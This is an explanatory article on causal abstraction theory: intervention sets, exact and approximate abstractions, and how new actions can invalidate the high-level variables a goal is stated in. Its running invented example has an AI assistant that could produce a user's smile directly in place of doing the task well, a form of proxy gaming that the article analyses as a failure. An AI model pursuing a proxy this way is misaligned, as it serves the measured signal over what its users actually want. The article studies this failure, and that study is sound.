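# When an agent gains new actions: causal abstractions, intervention sets and goals

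## What is a causal abstraction, and how can a goal depend on one?

A causal abstraction is a simplified causal model that can stand in for a more detailed one. It has fewer variables but predicts the same effects for a stated set of interventions, meaning changes someone makes from outside the system. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave the idea much of its current form by asking under what conditions a detailed model and a simplified one describe the same system.

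People often need coarse models. A political scientist can study an election voter by voter or through blocs such as midwestern blue-collar workers, an example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018). A neuroscientist can record single neurons or group them by the stimuli they respond to. Goals tend to be coarse too. A campaign manager wants to win over a bloc, and a doctor wants the patient to be well. An agent with such a goal uses the coarse model both to state what it wants and to work out how to get it. If the agent later gains an action outside the set for which the model was good, the model can stop working for either purpose.

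### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, giving its value in terms of the others and of outside factors. Rubenstein and colleagues give a small example, in which a room has a window and two light bulbs. B₁ and B₂ represent whether each bulb is lit, and L represents whether there is light in the room. There is light if either bulb is on or if an outside factor, such as daylight, provides it, so the equation for L is an "or" over the three. Each bulb and the outside factor is on with probability 0.5, independently of the rest, so the room is dark one time in eight.

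An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The notation is do(B₁=0), and the effect on the model is surgical: the equation for B₁ disappears, "B₁=0" takes its place, and every other equation stays as it was. With the first bulb out, the room is dark one time in four; with both out, one time in two. Doing differs from seeing. Someone who finds the room dark can infer that both bulbs are off. Someone who makes it dark by some other means, do(L=0), learns nothing about the bulbs, because the equation that tied L to them has gone. (There are gentler interventions as well, which swap one equation for another instead of for a constant. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call these "soft".)

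Now suppose the occupant cannot reach the light switch and has no curtains, but can unscrew the bulbs. Rubenstein and colleagues list exactly four interventions for this room: doing nothing, removing the first bulb, removing the second bulb, and removing both. These form the model's intervention set, the interventions whose effects the model has to predict correctly. The equations allow do(L=0), but the set excludes it because nobody in the room can do it.

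The intervention set belongs to a model and is distinct from an agent's action repertoire, which is everything the agent can do at a given time. For example, unscrewing a bulb is an action that carries out the intervention do(B₁=0), and flipping the switch would have carried out the same intervention. A causal model can make predictions about an action only after someone interprets the action as an intervention on the model's variables.

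How the two lists should relate is not fully settled. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "we care about for some reason or other", such as the ones under our control. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) considers only interventions that are scientifically meaningful or practically feasible. Of these two criteria, only feasibility clearly depends on what someone is able to do.

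### From molecules to temperature

A litre of gas holds roughly 10²² molecules. A low-level model of the gas would have variables for the position and velocity of each molecule, far too many for anyone to measure or compute with. A high-level model has only a few variables, such as temperature, pressure and volume. A function called the abstraction map, written τ, connects the two models by taking each low-level state to the high-level state that describes it.

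For temperature, τ multiplies each molecule's mass by the square of its velocity along one direction, then averages over molecules and directions. The result is the temperature, up to a constant. For example, four molecules of mass 1 moving along a line at velocities 1, −1, 3 and −3 give an average of 5. The average is still 5 if the molecules swap velocities, or if their velocities change to 2, −2, √6 and −√6. The map is useful because it discards nearly everything about the gas.

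The map makes the coarse model a causal one only if that model correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose someone heats the gas. One could, in principle, work out how the heating changes the motion of every molecule, and then compute the new temperature and pressure from those motions. One could also use only temperature, pressure and the gas laws. Rubenstein and colleagues count the two models as consistent when both methods give the same temperature and pressure.

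No one can set a temperature directly. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an explainer of the Rubenstein paper, points out that anyone who intervenes on a high-level variable has to do it through low-level ones, usually in one of many possible ways. A burner, a hot plate and a piston each warm a gas through a different sequence of molecular events. Temperature can serve as a causal variable because, for the purposes at hand, the choice among them makes no difference to what follows.

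### What a goal takes for granted

The obvious reason for an agent to state its goal in high-level terms is to help it plan. The world has far more detail than a planner can use, so an abstraction keeps only the distinctions that matter to a decision, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains for robots. Which distinctions matter depends on what the agent is trying to do. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist on the way to meet a friend. The cyclist thinks of the bicycle as a means of transport, to compare with the bus, when choosing a route, but as an object with a wheel and a tyre after a puncture.

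A deeper reason is that most of what people want has no other statement available. The essay *The Pointers Problem* treats a person as an agent with a causal model of the world who chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises E[u(H) | do(*a*)], where u is the utility function and H stands for the variables it depends on. Those variables are mostly ones the person infers and never observes: other people's happiness, for instance, and not the light that reaches the eye from their faces. A smiling face may be a rictus grin. Nor are the variables molecular. People had values long before they had heard of quantum fields, and still do not care about molecules as such. And yet they want their friends to be happy in fact, not merely to seem so. The essay finds it hard to say how all of this can be true together, since a high-level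 variable in someone's head may correspond to nothing in the world. Its example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. (An agent that gives up believing in ghosts and is left with such a goal is in an ontological crisis: its goal is not well defined in the world model it has come to use.)

Here, a "value-bearing abstraction" means a high-level variable in which an agent states its goal, together with that variable's causal relations. The definition includes these relations because the agent needs them to act, and because they are often part of why it has the goal. For example, a boiler operator wants to keep the temperature below some limit because of its effect on the pressure.

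A goal of this kind presupposes that its variable has a definite value in every state the agent can bring about. Temperature shows how this can fail. In thermal equilibrium, a liquid thermometer and an infrared one agree, though they work by different physics. In *How to define temperature in active systems?*, Hecht, Caprini and colleagues (2024) set out eight definitions of temperature and simulated a collection of particles that propel themselves, as swimming bacteria do. Near equilibrium the definitions agreed. Far from equilibrium, most of the definitions they computed fell into two groups, with roughly equal values within each group and very different values between them. Values in one group depend heavily on the particles' mass, while those in the other hardly depend on it. An instruction to keep such a fluid at 300 kelvin is therefore ambiguous, because an agent could satisfy it under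 one group of definitions while violating it under the other.

Physicists still have no generally accepted notion of temperature away from equilibrium. *Temperature Beyond Equilibrium in Isolated Quantum Many-Body Systems and Their Subsystems* (Fagotti, 2026) acknowledges this and proposes a definition for certain quantum systems. At equilibrium, one quantity plays all of temperature's roles, and Fagotti observes that each rival definition extends a different one of these roles beyond it. This diagnosis also applies to other concepts, since nobody has to choose which role defines a concept while the roles coincide.

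The goal also presupposes that the variable's causal relations hold in the states the agent can reach. These relations can fail even when the variable still has a value. With a valve open on the boiler, the gas inside still has a temperature, but heating it no longer raises the pressure as it did. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) gives the general requirement that detailed states with the same high-level label must lead to the same high-level result under intervention. If two states both count as "happy" but only one brings the user back the next day, the label omits information needed to predict whether the user will return.

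Both presuppositions need to hold in all the situations the agent can bring about, and only in those. The problems with bacterial fluids don't affect a household thermostat, because nothing it can do will produce such a fluid in the living room.

### An assistant and its user

The following example is invented for this reference, and the later sections keep returning to it. An assistant does a task for a user, well (W=1) or badly (W=0). Left to itself, the task goes well with probability 0.5. The user's contentment C follows the work, the user's smile S follows contentment, and so does the user's decision R to come back. The detailed model is:

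- W = 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0
- C = W
- S = C
- R = C

The high-level model keeps W and R but replaces contentment and smile with a single variable H, for "happy". Its equations are H = W and R = H. The assistant's goal is H = 1, so the value-bearing abstraction is H together with its links to W and R.

The assistant's repertoire has three members. It can do nothing, do the task badly, or do it well.

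| Action | Detailed outcome (W, C, S, R) | High-level outcome (W, H, R) | Chance that H=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,1,1,1 or 0,0,0,0, equally likely | 1,1,1 or 0,0,0, equally likely | 0.5 |
| do(W=0) | 0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | 0 |
| do(W=1) | 1,1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | 1 |

The two models give the same result in every row. The assistant can ignore the difference between contentment and smiles, use the three-variable model, and correctly choose do(W=1). The goal also meets both presuppositions, because "happy" has a value in every state that the assistant can produce and a happy user always returns.

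Four variables with two values each allow sixteen combinations, but only two ever occur. Contentment (C) and smile (S) are equal in both, so the abstraction map can compute H from either C or S without changing any prediction. Whoever wrote down the goal therefore never had to decide which of them "happy" meant.

### How a repertoire grows

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, have a simple way to model an agent that gains actions. *Action Pick-up in Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from the standard model of sequential choice, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. New actions join the existing set, and everything else stays fixed. This describes the change in the set of actions well enough, but it leaves out how the new actions become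 available, which matters for an abstraction.

An agent may acquire new physical means. For example, if someone hangs curtains in the room with the two bulbs, the occupant can shut out the daylight. Before the curtains were there, no sequence of the occupant's movements would have blocked it.

In other cases nothing physical changes, and the agent learns that it could have done something all along. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, model a decision maker who knows only some of the available actions and has a special "explore" move that may reveal more. Their examples include a video-game player who doesn't know that the game responds to eye movements in front of the webcam, and a mathematician looking for a proof technique. The chance of discovery can rise or fall with each failed attempt. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone gets closer with every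 failure, because the surface is finite, but someone looking for a proof may reasonably start to suspect that there isn't one. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the chance of discovery is too low, the decision maker can never learn to act near-optimally. A related case is a routine that an agent assembles from actions it already has, which *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) treats as essentially a new action.

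The third kind of growth is in control. The agent could already move certain things, but only together, and now it can move them separately or in combinations it chooses. Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, used this kind of growth to train a program that commands 50 to 100 units in the strategy game StarCraft. At first every unit had to take the same action. Then the program could command a few groups independently, then smaller groups within those. The units gained no new abilities, but the program could now reach states that it couldn't reach with the coarser commands. Finer control creates a problem for an abstraction that a brand-new tool may not. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) notes that when a high-level variable combines several low-level ones, some low-level interventions amount to only part of an intervention on it. For example, speeding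 up every molecule in a gas heats it, but speeding up a chosen dozen has no obvious description in terms of temperature.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the best achievable value never falls when an agent gains new actions, because the agent can always ignore them. This assumes that the reward is defined and correct in the newly reachable states. In a game, the designer supplies such a reward. A goal like "make the user happy" may not be defined or correct in those states, because its author fixed its meaning for the states that used to occur, using a model that gave correct predictions for the actions then available.

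Can new actions invalidate the abstraction a goal depends on, even if every mechanism in the world stays the same? And should validity be defined relative to the agent's set of actions, so that a simple model can be valid for an agent with three actions but invalid for one with four?

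## Why does an abstraction hold only for a stated set of interventions?

An abstraction holds only for a stated set of interventions because its definition requires it to hold only for those interventions, which somebody has to specify. Adding interventions to the set can make a valid abstraction invalid, even if every equation in the detailed model stays the same.

### Two routes to one prediction

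Rubenstein and colleagues call the relation between the two models an exact transformation. Each model has its own equations, its own probabilities for the outside factors and its own intervention set. Two functions connect them: the abstraction map τ, and an intervention map ω, which takes each low-level intervention to a high-level counterpart. If I is the low-level intervention set, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one when

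τ(P[i]) = Q[ω(i)] for every i in I.

P[i] is the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and τ(P[i]) is the distribution over high-level states that results from summarising it. Q[ω(i)] is the distribution that the high-level model predicts after ω(i), the counterpart of i. The commuting condition requires τ(P[i]) = Q[ω(i)] for every i in the stated set I, so that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. For an intervention outside I, the two results may differ completely, and the model still qualifies as an abstraction.

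The intervention map has to meet two further conditions. The first is that it must be surjective, meaning that every intervention in the high-level set is the counterpart of at least one in the low-level set. So if people can physically carry out all the low-level interventions, they can carry out all the high-level ones too. Without this condition, a high-level model could include an intervention that sets a gas to 300 kelvin even if no available burner or piston could do it.

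The map must also preserve order. One intervention comes before another if the second sets everything the first does, to the same values, and possibly more. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of a map that fails this requirement. X₁ equals 1 unless someone intervenes on it, X₂ varies at random, and the high-level variable Y is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y equal 1, and setting both to 0 makes Y equal 0. Someone can move from the first intervention to the second without undoing anything, but the corresponding high-level interventions, do(Y=1) and do(Y=0), contradict each other. The predictions match in every case, but the high-level model is wrong about which interventions can be combined.

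### Two bulbs and a fuse

In the room with two light bulbs, what the occupant can physically do determines both the intervention set and its order. Removing one bulb comes before removing both because the occupant can take out the first and then the second.

We can simplify this room further than Rubenstein and colleagues do by replacing the two bulbs with one variable B, which is 1 if at least one bulb is lit. If nobody intervenes, B is 1 with probability 0.75, and the room is light if B is 1 or there is daylight.

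Suppose the occupant can only pull a fuse that cuts off both bulbs. The intervention set then has two members, doing nothing and putting out both bulbs, and the simplified model correctly predicts the result of each. Now the occupant finds a ladder and can unscrew a single bulb.

| What the occupant does | Chance that some bulb is lit | Chance that the room is dark | High-level counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
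| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.125 | Doing nothing |
| Puts out both bulbs | 0 | 0.5 | do(B=0) |
| Puts out one bulb | 0.5 | 0.25 | None |

The last row has no counterpart. It leaves both B and the light uncertain, which rules out do(B=0), do(B=1) and setting the light directly. Doing nothing also fails, because it gives a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. A different model with the same two variables wouldn't help, since it could not assign both probabilities to doing nothing. The bulbs and the daylight work as they did before the ladder, so new actions can invalidate an abstraction without any change in the underlying mechanisms.

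A model can also be much simpler when few interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a model without causal loops, a modeller can drop any variable that no allowed intervention touches and treat its influence as noise. For example, if nobody can reach the bulbs, a model of the room can leave them out and include only the light.

Rubenstein and colleagues also consider several causes that affect several outcomes linearly, where each cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. A model with just the average cause and the average outcome is exact if every intervention sets all the causes, all the outcomes, or both. Setting a single cause has no counterpart in this model because it leaves the average cause uncertain. The researchers warn that none of the transformations they present would remain exact under larger intervention sets.

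### Ninety-nine voters

Beckers and Halpern use the example of 99 people voting on a proposition. The campaign in favour can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement (A₁ and A₂), one for each person's vote (X₁ to X₉₉, with 1 for yes), and one for the total number of yes votes. The simplified model divides the voters into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles. Its only variables are the two advertisements, the number of yes votes in each group (G₁, G₂ and G₃), and the winner.

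The only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, so ω is simple. It maps running the first advertisement in one model to running it in the other. Predicting all 99 votes and then adding them up by group gives the same probabilities as predicting the group totals directly.

Suppose someone can bribe voter 3, who belongs to the first group. The bribe is the intervention do(X₃=1), and Beckers and Halpern note that it isn't clear which high-level intervention should correspond to it. If each member of the group would otherwise vote yes independently with probability 0.5, the expected number of yes votes in the group is 16.5 without the bribe and 17 with it. Making no high-level intervention is wrong because it predicts an average of 16.5. The intervention do(G₁=17) gets the average right but predicts exactly 17 yes votes every time, when the real number could be anything from 1 to 33.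 The intervention do(A₁=1) would set the advertising, which the bribe doesn't change.

The simplified model can represent bribing the whole group. If someone dictates all 33 votes, and 20 of them are yes, the corresponding intervention in that model is do(G₁=20). It doesn't matter which 20 people vote yes, because the winner depends only on the total. The model can therefore represent much more than advertising, but not control over only part of a group.

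### Who fixes the set?

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive. They tighten it in four steps that gradually remove the modeller's choice of interventions.

| Notion | What it requires | Who fixes the intervention sets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Both routes give the same probabilities | The modeller chooses both sets, and ω |
| Uniform transformation | This works for every probability distribution over the low-level outside factors | The modeller, as before |
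| τ-abstraction | ω follows from τ, and every high-level state describes some low-level state | The modeller chooses the low-level set from interventions that have a counterpart; τ fixes the high-level set |
| Strong abstraction | The high-level set contains every possible high-level intervention | τ fixes both |
| Constructive abstraction | Each high-level variable also summarises its own separate group of low-level variables | τ fixes both |

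The first step is needed because well-chosen probabilities can make almost any transformation exact. Suppose one model describes a boiler and another, unrelated model describes an election. If the outside factors are fixed so that each model has only one possible outcome, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, then τ can send every state of the boiler to the single outcome of the election, and a similar map works in reverse. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. A uniform transformation rules this out because it must be exact for every probability distribution over the outside factors. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to requiring the two routes to agree for each setting of the outside factors.

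The second step restricts the intervention map ω, which can otherwise make two models agree even though their causal relations differ. For example, X₂ might copy X₁ in one model and be unrelated to it in another. The modeller allows interventions that set X₁ in the first model, and interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs "set X₁ to 0" with "set both to 0", the two models agree perfectly, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. Here τ leaves every state unchanged, but ω maps an intervention on one variable to an intervention on both. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ.

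Their procedure takes all the low-level states compatible with a low-level intervention and applies τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise, there is none. For the bribed voter, the compatible states give every value of G₁ from 1 to 33, but not 0. No high-level intervention rules out 0 while allowing all the other values, so do(X₃=1) has no counterpart.

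With a τ-abstraction, the modeller may leave out low-level interventions that have high-level counterparts. A strong abstraction must include every low-level intervention for which τ yields a counterpart, and it must cover every high-level intervention. It doesn't cover everything anyone could do to the system, because it excludes low-level interventions without a counterpart, such as the bribe. Constructive abstraction also excludes the bribe.

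The requirement is still demanding, as Beckers and Halpern show with a falling object. The detailed model has the object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height can vary, so the procedure gives "doing nothing" as the high-level counterpart. But if the object has a mass of 1 kilogram, a speed of 1 metre per second and a height of 1 metre, doubling its mass raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule and its potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62 joules. Doing nothing in the high-level model leaves both energies unchanged, so the energy model is not a strong abstraction. It is a τ-abstraction if the modeller allows only interventions that set all three quantities together.

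Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state that any nontrivial abstraction leaves some low-level interventions without a high-level equivalent. This is slightly too broad, because a model that only rounds each variable to fewer values gives every low-level intervention a counterpart, as one of their lemmas implies. The rule does hold in the usual case, where a high-level variable combines several low-level ones that matter separately. Their method allows low-level interventions only on whole groups of variables, and they suggest that the modeller may need to change the groups if this doesn't suit an application.

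*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) considers all possible interventions instead of a reduced set, and presents this as an advantage of its approach.

The paper's example summarises four variables with two, and the equations checked there concern interventions on both members of a pair together. So "all possible interventions" appears to mean all interventions on the simplified model's variables, which would exclude an intervention on only one member of a pair.

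### Too few interventions

If a modeller tries to avoid all these failures by allowing very few interventions, the high-level model has very little to get right. Xia and Bareinboim show this with an alarm that should ring if there is an earthquake or smoke. Each hazard has a probability of 0.5, and noise reverses the alarm's behaviour half the time. The simplified model replaces the two hazards with a single variable, "disaster".

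The simplified model counts as an exact transformation whether or not disasters affect the alarm in it, even when the allowed interventions include setting the alarm and setting both hazards to any values. Both versions qualify because noise makes the alarm ring with probability 0.5 whatever happens. If doing nothing is the only allowed intervention, a model can qualify even when its high-level variable "alarm" stands for smoke and "disaster" stands for "there is no earthquake, or the alarm is ringing".

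Requiring a τ-abstraction rules out the version in which disasters have no influence. When the noise does not reverse the alarm, the alarm in the detailed model is silent without a hazard and rings if someone causes an earthquake. That version cannot reproduce this difference because its alarm does not depend on disasters.

But this stricter definition does not solve the problem of a sparse intervention set. Suppose noise in the example now reverses the alarm only one time in ten. Disasters still happen 75% of the time, and the alarm is now a fairly reliable sign of them. In the sensible model, disasters set off the alarm. A backward model has the alarm cause disasters, with noise reversing the effect one time in ten. If the backward model's outside factors are suitably correlated, it reproduces everything an observer would see, so both models are τ-abstractions of the same system as long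 as doing nothing is the only allowed intervention.

They lead to very different decisions. The backward model predicts that silencing the alarm would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 10%, when in fact it would change nothing. Adding "silence the alarm" to the intervention set exposes the error. The modeller therefore needs to include enough interventions to rule out models that are badly wrong about causes, but including too many may rule out every simple model.

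### When nearly right is enough

So far, a single wrong prediction has disqualified a model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* relaxes this requirement because high-level models in science are generally only approximate. One of its examples is a high-level model of El Niño that summarises wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across a grid of points in the Pacific. The summary is informative about the climate but doesn't reproduce the climate's behaviour exactly.

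The paper measures how far apart the two routes end up. Take a low-level intervention and a setting of the outside factors. Work out the detailed result and summarise it, then work out the high-level prediction, and measure the distance between the two. Average this distance over the outside factors, and take the largest average for any allowed intervention. If it is at most α, the model is an approximate abstraction with error α, and an error of zero brings back the exact definition. (The calculation also uses whichever matching of low-level to high-level outside factors gives the smallest error.)

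The measure of distance depends on the application. A researcher who isn't interested in people's height can give errors about height no weight, so a model that is excellent for that researcher's purpose may be poor for another.

When a model's error is the largest error over the intervention set, an intervention that nobody has in mind may determine it. For example, one way to bring a room to an average of 70°F is to superheat a corner and freeze the rest, which is not what people intend when they turn up a thermostat. The paper therefore puts a probability distribution over the low-level interventions that could carry out each high-level one, and averages the error over them. If the heater has a fan, for instance, it will most likely spread the warmth fairly evenly, so interventions that do this get more weight.

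Suppose that the model's prediction is off by half a degree when the heat spreads evenly and by 40 degrees when it doesn't. If uneven heating happens one time in a thousand, the largest error is 40 degrees, but the average is about 0.54. The average is low partly because the heater rarely heats unevenly. Someone who could choose how to distribute the heat, and had a reason to prefer uneven heating, would face the 40-degree error every time.

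### More general kinds of intervention

Another response to the bribed voter is to allow more kinds of high-level intervention. The bribe changes the equation for the first group's total to one plus the yes votes of the other 32 members. This is a soft intervention, because it changes the equation without fixing the total. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to interventions of this kind. But the high-level model must then represent how many votes in the group someone has fixed, a detail that the grouping was meant to remove.

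*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general kind of intervention, called an "interventional", which replaces a variable's equation with a new one that can depend on the old. The paper needs this generality for neural networks, where a single concept may be spread over many artificial neurons that also carry other concepts, so there is no separate group of neurons to set. Some families of interventionals still behave like ordinary interventions on a different set of variables, obtained by translating the original ones. For these families, the theory works much as before.

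In neural networks, feasibility hardly limits the intervention set. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate every low-level variable of a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with the weather, a brain or an economy. A researcher who leaves an intervention out must therefore have another reason, such as not being interested in its effects.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) puts these definitions into a common framework using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. It replaces the intervention set with a set of queries, which are questions people put to a model. Interventions are one type of query. An abstraction can go upward, mapping some low-level queries to high-level ones, or downward, mapping each high-level query to a way of answering it at the low level. Exact transformations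 go upward, and the map need not cover every low-level intervention. Constructive abstractions go downward, so they don't require a high-level counterpart for every low-level intervention.

Lorenz and Tull also use the word "strong" for an abstraction that covers all high-level interventions, but they let the modeller state which low-level interventions to consider. They rework the voting example as a constructive abstraction, with interventions on whole groups of voters. Their framework is much more general than Rubenstein and colleagues' original one, but an abstraction still holds relative to a stated set of queries.

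### Enlarging the set

Suppose the detailed model, the abstraction map τ and the high-level model's equations and probabilities stay fixed. Enlarging the intervention set can then make a valid abstraction invalid, but can never make an invalid one valid. To prove this, let I be an intervention set, and let I⁺ be a larger set that contains it.

1. Suppose that the high-level model is exact for I⁺. Then there is an intervention map ω for which τ(P[i]) = Q[ω(i)] for every i in I⁺.
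2. Every member of I is also a member of I⁺, so the equation holds for every i in I.
3. The map ω preserves order on I⁺, so it preserves order on I.
4. Let the high-level intervention set consist of just the counterparts of the members of I. Then ω is surjective as well.

The model is therefore exact for I. It follows that a model which fails for I must also fail for I⁺.

An abstraction holds only for a stated set of interventions because its definition requires the two routes to agree for every intervention in that set. Adding an intervention can therefore break the abstraction, though the definition doesn't establish how often this happens. The abstraction still holds if the two routes also agree for the new intervention and ω still preserves order. The same argument applies to uniform transformations and τ-abstractions.

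Step 4 matters because the high-level set has to shrink along with the low-level one. If the occupant of the room loses access to the fuse and the ladder but the model still lists do(B=0), that intervention no longer has a physical counterpart, so ω is no longer surjective. The model's predictions are still as accurate as before, and removing do(B=0) from its list makes ω surjective again.

Adding interventions to the set cannot lower an approximate abstraction's largest error over that set, but it can lower the average error. For example, if the owner of the heated room installs a second heater that spreads warmth more evenly, and uses it most of the time, uneven heating becomes rarer and the model's average error falls.

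The proof also keeps τ and the high-level model fixed, but a modeller may be able to change them. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the map leaving every state unchanged gives an exact transformation, so the detailed model is exact for any set of interventions on its own variables. An agent that gains new interventions on those variables can therefore always use the detailed model instead, if it has one and can compute with it.

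## What can one new action do to an abstraction that worked?

Suppose the assistant learns to make its user smile without working on the task, for instance by pointing a camera at the user and asking for a smile. This action carries out the intervention do(S=1), which replaces the equation S = C with S = 1.

The task still goes well half the time, and the user is still content exactly when it does. The user now smiles either way, but comes back only when content. The two possible outcomes for (W, C, S, R) are therefore (1,1,1,1) and (0,0,1,0), and they are equally likely. The second could not occur under the old repertoire, because the user smiled only when content.

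### Two readings of "happy"

While contentment and smiles always agreed, H could stand for either.

If H is defined as S, the new action sets H to 1. The equation R = H then predicts that the user always returns, but the user returns only half the time. Weakening the equation to "happy users return half the time" doesn't help, because a user who smiles after a job well done returns every time.

If H means C, the new action changes nothing that the high-level model describes. (W, H, R) is 1,1,1 or 0,0,0 with equal probability, as when the assistant does nothing, so the abstraction still holds. With this meaning of H, it would hold under any intervention on the four detailed variables, because no other variable depends on the smile.

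The best action also depends on which of the two readings is used. Suppose the assistant incurs a penalty of 0.2 for doing the task well and 0.1 for producing a smile directly, and each action's score is the probability that H=1, minus the penalty.

| Action | Cost | Score if H means S | Score if H means C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do(W=1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| do(S=1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
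| Both together | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Before the assistant could produce smiles, doing the task was the best action under both readings. Now producing the smile is best under the smile reading but worse than doing nothing under the contentment reading. If the user cares about contentment and the assistant pursues smiles, it scores 0.4 by the user's standard instead of a possible 0.8. The opposite mistake loses only 0.1.

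Whether the two readings disagree depends on the penalty for a direct smile. If the penalty were 0.25, a direct smile would score 0.75 on the first reading and 0.25 on the second, and doing the task would still score highest on both. The word "happy" would be just as ambiguous, but the assistant's behaviour would not reveal it.

The assistant can't tell from its records whether the goal was about smiles or contentment. Every "happy" user in them was both content and smiling, so more records like these would still fit both readings equally well. Trying the new action would show that one can occur without the other, but not which one the goal was about. To learn that, the assistant needs another source of information, such as whoever set the goal.

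Four definitions of H fit the old cases: contentment, a smile, both together, or at least one of the two. They all fit because the old cases fix H only when contentment and a smile are both present or both absent, which leaves the other two combinations open. The new action produces users who smile but are discontented, so someone now has to decide whether they count as happy. If they don't, "contentment" and "both together" remain, and the choice between those makes no difference until the assistant can produce a user who is content but not smiling.

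### Four outcomes

An abstraction still holds after a new action is added if some high-level intervention captures the action's full effect on the high-level variables. In the earlier notation, a new action *a* needs a high-level intervention *j* such that τ(P[*a*]) = Q[*j*], and adding the pair must preserve the order of interventions. Beckers and Halpern also require *j* to be the counterpart that τ assigns to *a*. So one checks first whether the action has a counterpart, and then whether that counterpart gives the right prediction.

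For do(S=1), the result depends on what H stands for.

| What H stands for | Counterpart of do(S=1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment (C) | Doing nothing | The model absorbs the action |
| A smile (S) | do(H=1) | The variable survives, but the law R = H fails |
| Nobody has decided | Depends on the decision | The variable is ambiguous |
| A score, C + S | None | The model has nothing to say about the action |

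**The high-level model needs no change.** This can also happen when the new action is another way to do something the agent could already do. For example, a faster tool for the task gives the assistant another way to carry out do(W=1).

An abstraction can fail even when the new action has a counterpart in the abstract model. In the falling-object example, changing the mass counts as "doing nothing" in the energy model, yet both energies change.

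A researcher can also cheat by counting an action as an intervention on a variable only when the result matches her model's prediction. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, imagine a researcher who is sure that A causes B. She tells a colleague to set B to 5 and predicts that A will vary as before. He does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now stuck at 1. She replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his next attempt only because it matches her prediction. Jørgensen et al. prove that under this rule every causal model that fits the undisturbed data is also valid for actions, so no experiment could refute it. They also show that several requirements that each look reasonable lead to this rule when combined.

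Someone could defend the assistant's old model in the same way. A forced smile, the defender would say, isn't a real case of making the user happy, because a happy user would have come back. If H means S, this is cheating. The forced smile sets S, so it sets H, and the prediction about R is wrong. Working out the counterpart from τ before looking at the result prevents the evasion. (A defender who says that H meant C all along may be right, but has to accept what follows for the goal too, including the score of 0.4.)

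**The variable is still well defined, but one equation is wrong.** If H means S, every user still has a definite value of H, and only the equation R = H fails. Replacing it with R = W repairs the model. Under do(H=1), the new model correctly predicts that the user is certain to be happy and returns only if the task went well. It also gives the right results for the three old actions.

But in the repaired model, happiness has no effects. In the old model, being happy made a user come back, whereas in the new one good work causes both the happiness and the return. An assistant whose owner wanted happy users for the sake of repeat business can still pursue H=1, but it no longer has a reason to.

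The repaired law, R = W, would also fail if the assistant later found a way to make users content however the task went, which is the intervention do(C=1). These users would smile and return even if the work was bad.

In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, a law fails even though its variable stays clear. A drug comes in two doses, and a high-level variable records whether a patient took both. Among patients who chose to take both, about 85% recover. If doctors make everybody take both, only 50% recover. The drug works only for wealthy patients, who have better food and care, and about 94% of those who chose both doses were wealthy. "Took both doses" means the same thing before and after doctors can impose the treatment. The model needs a new equation for recovery that allows for wealth as a hidden factor, and Xia and Bareinboim's algorithm produces one.

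**The variable becomes ambiguous.** No equation is wrong yet, because nobody has finished defining the variable. This is worse for a goal than a false equation, because the assistant can discover by experiment that R = H is false and correct it, but it can't learn what its instructions meant by experimenting on users.

**The action has no counterpart.** Suppose the designers had measured happiness by adding contentment and smile, on a scale from 0 to 2. The old actions only produced 0 or 2. A forced smile rules out 0 but leaves 1 and 2 possible, and no high-level intervention does that. The bribed voter was a similar case. A gap like this may be less dangerous than a false law, because an assistant that finds no counterpart can tell that its model doesn't cover the action. With H = S, the model does cover the action, and the assistant would be confident in a wrong answer.

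### When no equation will do

Replacing R = H with R = W worked because another variable in the model carried the missing information. Often no other variable does, as in Xia and Bareinboim's model of cholesterol and heart disease. In that model, two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, are each high nine times in ten if a person's diet is poor and low nine times in ten if it is good. The person gets heart disease only if LDL is high and HDL is low, except that noise reverses the result one time in ten. A data scientist combines the two into "total cholesterol", which is the number of kinds that are high (0, 1 or 2).

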